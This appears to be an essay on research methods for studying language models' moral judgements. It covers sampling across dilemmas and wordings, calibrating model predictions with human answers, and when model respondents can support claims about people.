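A study's target population is the set of people, models or questions about which it wants to draw a conclusion. Research on models' moral judgements has had three such targets, and each needs a different sample:

- A claim about human respondents, such as "most Americans would divert the trolley", needs a sample of those people. If it covers more than one case, it also needs a sample of vignettes.
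- A claim about one model's answers across equivalent questions, such as "this model approves of diverting the trolley however one asks", needs a sample of wordings, answer formats and option orders, with repeated requests on more than one date. A claim about the model's moral outlook also needs a sample of vignettes.
- A claim about language models in general needs models from different developers and periods, each tested as thoroughly as a claim about that model alone would require.

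A researcher who sends one vignette to one model 100,000 times in the same wording has a large sample of that model's answers to that prompt, but a sample of only one vignette, one wording and one model.

### A thousand requests to one model

People who judge a vignette differ in upbringing, temperament and values. If the researcher chose them at random, the spread of their answers shows how answers would vary across the wider public. Sending a model the same prompt a thousand times samples repeatedly from a single set of probabilities. The results show precisely how often that model gives each verdict to that prompt, but not how people's answers vary.

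Lin (2027), reviewing psychological research on language models in *From Prompts to Constructs*, accepts that answers from separate conversations may be independent draws from one model's output, but argues that treating them as independent participants makes confidence intervals far too narrow. Lin cites an experiment in which simulated people failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", where many people's errors cancel out and the average guess is accurate. The simulated people all drew on the same model's knowledge, so their errors were not independent.

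In the yes-no experiment, Huang sent 1,353,104 requests, an average of nearly 59,000 for each of the 23 configurations, but used the dilemma as the unit of inference. Huang notes that the large number of requests makes the cell estimates stable but does not add degrees of freedom. To calculate a confidence interval, Huang repeatedly drew 18 dilemmas at random from the 18 in the main results, allowing repeats, and recalculated the estimate each time. The interval therefore reflects how much the result depends on which dilemmas were in the set. GPT-5.6-Luna's pull towards affirming is estimated at 0.42, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.58.

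A formula shows why more requests would hardly narrow that interval. Suppose a researcher sends each of *J* dilemmas to a model *R* times. Let τ be the standard deviation of the model's true approval rates across dilemmas, and σ the typical standard deviation of repeated answers to one dilemma. The standard error of the average approval rate is then

*SE* = √(τ²/*J* + σ²/(*JR*))

Extra requests per dilemma shrink only the second term. With 18 dilemmas, a τ of 30 percentage points and a σ of 40, the standard error is 7.7 points with ten requests per dilemma and 7.1 with a thousand. With 36 dilemmas and ten requests each, it is 5.4. A researcher who treated 18,000 requests as 18,000 respondents would report a standard error of about 0.4 points.

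Even Huang's wider intervals cover only some of the uncertainty. The dilemmas came from earlier studies and were not randomly selected, so the results extend at best to similar dilemmas. Huang also held the wordings fixed, so the intervals do not show how much a new set of wordings would change the estimates. Almost all the requests had no system prompt, whereas commercial chatbots usually have one. Because a model can change while its name stays the same, Huang counts the date as part of what the experiment measured.

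### From several models to models in general

Twelve of Huang's 23 configurations had a detectable bias towards "no", but this does not show that about half of all language models have one. The sample included twelve configurations of Claude and only two of Gemini, and a different mix could have given a different share. Models from one developer also tend to share training data and methods, so ten models from three companies are less informative than ten unrelated ones.

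There is no complete list of models from which to draw a random sample, and it is unclear how to weight the models that are sampled. Weighting models equally suits a question about how training affects moral judgement. A question about the advice the public receives calls for weighting models by their number of users, which could make two or three chatbots count for more than all the others combined.

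Excluding models can change the result too. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) tested 30 models on utilitarian dilemmas. It reports that models tend to reject harming one person for the greater good but strongly endorse impartial concern for everyone's welfare, a combination that matches neither ordinary people's views nor the main moral theories. However, it discarded measurements for five models as too inconsistent, and the answers varied with model size. The finding therefore describes chat models that answer consistently, and it may not hold for a group with a different mix of sizes.

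A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that every chatbot prefers "no", and Huang found several. But a claim about "most models" or what "models tend to" do needs support from a broad sample.

### Treating model and human answers as interchangeable

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways that model answers could support a claim about people. A researcher can argue that model and human answers are interchangeable, or correct the model's answers with answers from people.

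The argument that model and human answers are interchangeable begins with a study in which people and a model have answered the same questions. If their answers are similar enough, the researcher uses the model alone on related questions. Researchers judge similarity in different ways. Some check whether the model reproduces the direction of known effects, others whether its effect sizes correlate with human ones, and others whether readers can tell its answers from a person's.

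Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the rate fell from 77% to 42%. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations.

These figures matter even when a researcher is only looking for hypotheses worth testing. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate effects are real, and that a model flags 81% of the real effects and 83% of the others. It would flag about eight real effects and 75 false ones, so a flagged effect would be no more likely to be real than one picked at random. This is close to a worst case, because both percentages are upper limits and some of the non-significant human results may reflect real effects that the original samples were too small to detect. Ranking candidates by the size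 of the simulated effect might also work better than testing for significance. Still, the example shows why agreement on known effects is not enough to make a model useful for choosing hypotheses.

Uncorrected model answers are best used for exploration, because people will later answer the question and expose any error. For example, simulated respondents can reveal an ambiguous instruction. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a method in which researchers read the models' written reasoning to check whether simulated people from different demographic groups understand a question the same way, then fix the question before any real person sees it.

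Hullman and colleagues argue that interchangeability is not a sound basis for confirmatory research, in which a researcher tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. They cite two conditions that would justify substituting a model for people. The model must not have trained on any of the scenarios to which the conclusion applies, and replacing human answers with the model's must leave the quantity of interest unchanged.

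The second condition can fail even when a model is accurate on average. Suppose 63% of men and 57% of women approve of an action, and a model estimates 60% for both. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the model's overall average is right, but its estimates omit the six-point difference between the sexes. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

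A researcher could establish the second condition only by knowing the human result, in which case she would not need the model. The first is also hard to establish, because the developers of the largest models do not publish their training data. A researcher who only wants to measure how well a model predicts people can avoid this problem by defining a finite set of vignettes, such as every combination of a few features, and testing people on a random selection. The model's accuracy on that selection then estimates its accuracy on the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of the vignettes.

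### Correcting the model with answers from people

The alternative is calibration, which means correcting model answers statistically with real people's answers to the same questions. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treat people as the gold standard and model predictions as potentially informative extra observations. The simplest calibrated estimate of an average is

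estimate = model average for everyone + (human average − model average in the paired sample)

The paired sample contains the people for whom the researcher has both a real answer and a prediction. Suppose a model receives descriptions of 10,000 people who represent the public, and predicts that 80% of them approve of some action. The researcher then asks 200 of them, chosen at random. Of these 200, 62% approve, although the model predicted 78%. The calibrated estimate is

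80% + (62% − 78%) = 64%

The model was 16 points too high in the paired sample, so the researcher subtracts 16 points from its overall figure. The result is two points above the plain human average because the model predicts slightly less approval among these 200 people than among all 10,000. If she had relied only on the 10,000 predictions, she would have reported 80% with a margin of error of less than one point.

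Calibration uses human answers to set the level of the estimate, so even large errors in the model's answers don't bias it. Calibration can therefore support a confirmatory claim about people, if its assumptions hold. The model's accuracy affects only how much precision the researcher gains.

### How many extra people a model is worth

Taking the full two points on trust is not always wise. If the model cannot tell who is likely to approve, its predictions only add noise. A more general estimate gives the model's information a weight λ:

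estimate = human average − λ × (model average in the paired sample − model average for everyone)

With λ = 1 this is the 64% above, and with λ = 0 it is the plain human average of 62%. Let *n* be the number of people in the paired sample, σ_H and σ_M the standard deviations of human answers and model predictions, and ρ the correlation between them across individuals. If model answers are unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

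(σ_H² − 2λρσ_Hσ_M + λ²σ_M²) / *n*

The best weight is λ = ρσ_H/σ_M, which reduces the variance to σ_H²(1 − ρ²)/*n*. The estimate from *n* people is then as precise as one from *n*/(1 − ρ²) people without a model. The table shows the result for 200 people, assuming in the middle column that the predictions vary as much as the human answers.

| Correlation with individual answers | Worth with a weight of 1 | Worth with the best weight |
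|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 people | 200 people |
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

With a weight of 1, a weak model makes the estimate less precise than the human answers alone, but with the best weight even a useless model does not reduce precision. If a model predicts the same answer for everyone, as in the "correct answer" effect, its two averages are identical, so the correction is zero and the estimate is only as precise as the 200 people's answers alone.

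The correlation in this formula measures how well the model predicts which people approve of a particular act. Studies of moral vignettes usually report a different correlation, which compares average ratings across different acts. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the age, sex, country, education, job, religion and place of residence of 16,000 real survey respondents and asked it to predict their answers to 36 questions about family values. The predictions correlated with the respondents' answers at 0.28. At that correlation, combining the model's predictions with answers from 200 people would give an estimate about as precise as answers from 217 people alone. The gain on a single question would probably be smaller, because part of the correlation comes from differences between questions.

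Results with real moral dilemmas are similar. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones, which gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. If the formula for averages applies, this gain implies a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions, after allowing for the limited number of predictions. Even at that maximum, it took about 78 predictions to match one extra human decision, so adding predictions is worthwhile only if a human answer costs more than about 78 model answers.

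### What the correction assumes

The calibrated estimate is trustworthy only under certain sampling conditions:

- The paired sample and the larger set must represent the same population. The researcher either selects people for the paired sample at random or knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly.
- The model must not have trained on the answers in the study, and the researcher must not choose the prompt by checking which one best fits the paired sample.
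- The same model, with the same prompt and settings, must produce both sets of predictions. If it drifts between them, the error measured in one set no longer applies to the other.
- The paired sample must be large enough to estimate the model's error reliably. Even then, chance can make the correction too large or too small in a particular study.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* compared 252 defensible ways of generating simulated respondents and found that their agreement with human data varied substantially. This variation makes it tempting to tune the prompt, so researchers should choose a method before the study or use data from a separate group of people to choose it.

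The first condition is the hardest to meet in moral psychology, where many samples consist of students or paid online volunteers. If the 200 people are undergraduates, calibration makes the model's answers resemble those of undergraduates. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that adjusts for unrepresentative samples, but it requires a correct model of either who took part or how people answer.

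Each quantity also needs its own correction. A researcher who knows that a model overestimates approval by 16 points on average still does not know whether it exaggerates the difference between conservatives and progressives, or between "save" and "kill" wordings. To find out, the researcher needs paired answers from both groups or under both wordings.

In a randomised experiment, a researcher can use predictions more safely still. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a model's predictions of each participant's outcome to adjust for chance differences between the groups. All participants are real people, and the estimated effect stays unbiased. In one setting, the method improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would have. This gain was much larger than in the moral dilemmas, perhaps because the outcomes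 were easier to predict.

### Questions that nobody has answered yet

Calibration does not help with a question that people have never been asked. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) offer a partial solution in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Chengpiao Huang, not the Haonan Huang of the yes-no experiment). They use similar questions that people have already answered to find out how far to trust a model on the new one.

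For each question where the human average is known, the method calculates a confidence interval from a small number of simulated answers and checks whether it contains that average. As simulated answers are added, the interval narrows around the model's average, and if the model's average is wrong, the interval eventually misses the human one. In the paper's example, the true rate is 40% and the model's is 60%, and the interval misses the true rate once there are about 18 simulated answers. For the new question, the method uses the largest number of simulated answers at which such misses are still acceptably rare.

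The same procedure estimates how many real people would be as informative as a model. Huang and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. On 385 questions about American social and political opinions, GPT-4o did best and was as informative as about 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, every model was as informative as about 20 people or fewer.

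A survey of 58 people has a margin of error of up to 13 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. A survey of that size might be enough to tell a nearly unanimous verdict from an even split, but it could not detect most of the framing effects found in people. The guarantee also holds only on average, for new questions of the same kind as the known ones. A researcher who calibrated a model on familiar vignettes would have no guarantee for reworded ones, where models have failed to follow changes in meaning.

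### Surrogates tested against people in 2026

Dillion and colleagues report the most favourable recent results for moral judgement. Across 144 scenarios, Americans' average ratings correlated with the models' ratings, with correlations ranging from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. On the 72 newly written scenarios alone, the correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, so memorised scenarios cannot explain most of the agreement.

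The errors were still large compared with the effects that psychologists study. GPT-5 was typically off by about one point on the scale from −4 to +4, and Qwen3 32B, the most accurate model, by about three-quarters of a point. When the human sample was split in half, the two halves' averages differed by only 0.23 points on average. An average-sized wording effect, half a standard deviation, would be roughly 0.8 to 1.1 points on this scale. Errors as large as the models' could therefore hide such an effect or produce a false one, unless the errors on the two wordings happened to cancel.

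Agreement was weaker on questions about family values from a survey in 32 countries. GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with national averages at 0.60, and Llama 3.3 70B's at 0.50. The survey data came out after both models' training had ended.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked whether models predict individuals' answers better than a very simple "demographic lookup", which assumes that each person will give the most common answer among people of the same age, sex, education and so on. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on 10 questions from a survey of American attitudes and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries.

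On the American questions, the lookup predicted 58.9% of answers correctly, and the best model only matched it. On the international questions, the lookup predicted 38.8% correctly and the best model 27.7%. The models' answers also depended far too much on group membership. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest.

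The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the lookup used thousands of real answers to the same questions. A researcher with a new question has no such answers to draw on, and a model that is worse than a lookup may still be better than nothing. But the result undermines the idea that a persona prompt makes a model reproduce a particular person's views. When Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer, the models estimated the overall spread of opinion among Americans quite accurately, so they were much better at describing a population than at imitating its members.

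More detailed personas might help. Hullman and colleagues describe simulations based on long interviews with 1,000 people, which predicted those people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. But *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas fail to make simulations faithful to individuals. In either case, a researcher who interviews 1,000 people to build personas could ask them her question directly.

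Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, repeated a whole experiment with three models in place of the participants. In the original, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw an AI-generated label assessing each headline's credibility. The researchers gave each model a description of each participant and the same headlines, then analysed the human and model ratings in the same way.

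| | Extra credence for headlines that favour one's own side | Variation in ratings due to the labels | Correlation with the changes people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 points | 0.3% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.2% | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.18 | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 16.8% | 0.72 |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human results on all three measures. Llama showed no political bias, and the labels changed its ratings far more than they changed people's. All three models would have led a researcher to conclude correctly that labels change ratings, but only GPT-5.2 would have given roughly the right size for the effect. Without the human data, the researcher could not have confirmed which model was accurate. Being larger and newer would not have been enough reason to choose a model, because Chen and colleagues' results show that more capable models do not reliably imitate people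 better.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that in healthcare, models reliably simulated some stages of people's moral reasoning but deviated systematically on consequential decisions. A model that matches people's judgements of how wrong something is may therefore not predict what they would do about it.

### Lin's validity framework

Lin's framework calls for more evidence for more ambitious claims. It draws on two traditions in psychology, one concerned with whether a score measures what its name suggests and the other with whether a study shows that one thing caused another. The examples in the table apply the framework to moral judgement.

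| Use of the model | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The model sorts people's written reasons into categories | Accuracy against a known standard, under different prompts |
| Describing the model's behaviour | "The model prefers inaction" | Consistent answers to equivalent questions, evidence that they measure a preference for inaction, and a test without confounding differences between prompts |
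| Simulating people | "People prefer inaction too" | All of the above, plus a match with human data that persists across wordings, tasks and groups |
| Explaining human thought | "People prefer inaction for the same reason as the model" | All of the above, plus evidence that the model's internal processes are informative about human ones |

Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a statistical pattern that researchers mistake for a psychological trait. If a model favoured the word "no" and a researcher reported its answers as a preference for inaction, that preference would be a measurement phantom.

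Inconsistent answers also limit how closely a model's verdicts can correlate with human judgements. The correlation between a measure and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. If a model's verdicts under two equivalent wordings correlate at 0.40, its verdicts under either wording can correlate with human judgements at no more than 0.63. Averaging the verdicts from four such wordings would raise the reliability to about 0.73 and the limit to 0.85, which is another reason to sample wordings.

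Lin also warns that a model may change more of the situation than the researcher intended. In one study, simulated customers became *more* likely to buy a product when the prompt gave its price as $8 instead of $5, apparently because the model inferred that competitors' prices had risen too. Changing only a victim's age in a vignette could cause the same problem if the model infers other differences from it, since people also make such inferences but may not make the same ones.

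Lin and Hullman et al. require different amounts of validation for a claim about people, but their positions are compatible because they concern different uses of a model. Lin requires a long chain of evidence before a model can stand in for people. In the calibrated studies that Hullman et al. describe, the researcher uses the model only to make predictions and doesn't claim that it thinks or even answers as people do. Because she checks those predictions against human answers, her estimate is valid even if the model's answers measure nothing.

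### When each conclusion is justified

| Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|
| A vignette or hypothesis is worth testing | People will answer it before anyone draws a conclusion |
| A model takes a certain position on a set of dilemmas | Answers balanced across formats and wordings, uncertainty calculated across dilemmas, and a stated version and date |
| Language models tend to take that position | The same evidence for models from many developers, with inconsistent models reported rather than dropped |
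| A certain share of a population approves of an act | A paired human sample that represents the population, and a prompt fixed in advance |
| A frame or group membership changes people's verdicts | Paired human answers under each frame or in each group |
| People would answer a new question in a certain way | Similar questions with known human answers, and an interval wide enough to allow for the model's past errors |

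No row allows a researcher to infer from model answers alone why people judge as they do. Model answers can suggest an explanation, but testing it requires an experiment on people.

### The case for model respondents in moral psychology

The best argument for using model respondents is that they could help with the shortage of vignettes. Human experiments on moral framing have used very few vignettes, and most of the results in McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis came from the disease problem or a close variant. Recruiting more people to judge the same problem does not show how framing affects moral judgement in general.

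A researcher could instead write thousands of vignettes, have a model judge each one under both wordings, and test a random 100 of them on people. The calibration formula then applies with vignettes in place of people. If the model's framing effects correlated at 0.7 with the human effects across vignettes, the 100 vignettes would estimate the average human effect as precisely as up to 196 vignettes tested without the model, and the model's errors would not bias that estimate.

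Nobody has yet shown that the correlation is that high. Dillion and colleagues found agreement on how good or bad acts are, not on how much a change of wording alters a verdict. Sauter and Schirmer measured shifts in both people and models, but with too few people per dilemma to tell whether the shifts agreed. A larger version of their survey would show whether this use of models is worthwhile.

### The case against

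In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) replied to Dillion and colleagues' proposal by arguing that human subjects are indispensable to moral psychology. Later evidence gives their conclusion considerable support. Models agree with people best on acts that almost everyone judges alike, where another survey would teach psychologists little. They do worse on divided opinions, small changes of meaning and differences between groups, which are what moral psychologists most want to study.

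Calibration avoids bias but needs human answers to the question being studied. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough of those answers to measure a model's error would be just as happy using the human answers alone. With the 13% gain found for moral dilemmas, a researcher often would be just as happy without the model. Hullman and colleagues also worry that researchers will increasingly choose questions that suit models, and mistake a large number of simulated studies for a broad view of human behaviour.

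The restrictionist question poses a further problem, because the share of judgements that a frame determines depends on how the same person would have answered under another wording. A researcher can put both wordings to a persona, but its two answers come from the model's probabilities and may not match how any actual person would answer. Models predict individuals poorly even under a single wording, so researchers cannot count how many people would change their verdicts by counting how many personas do.
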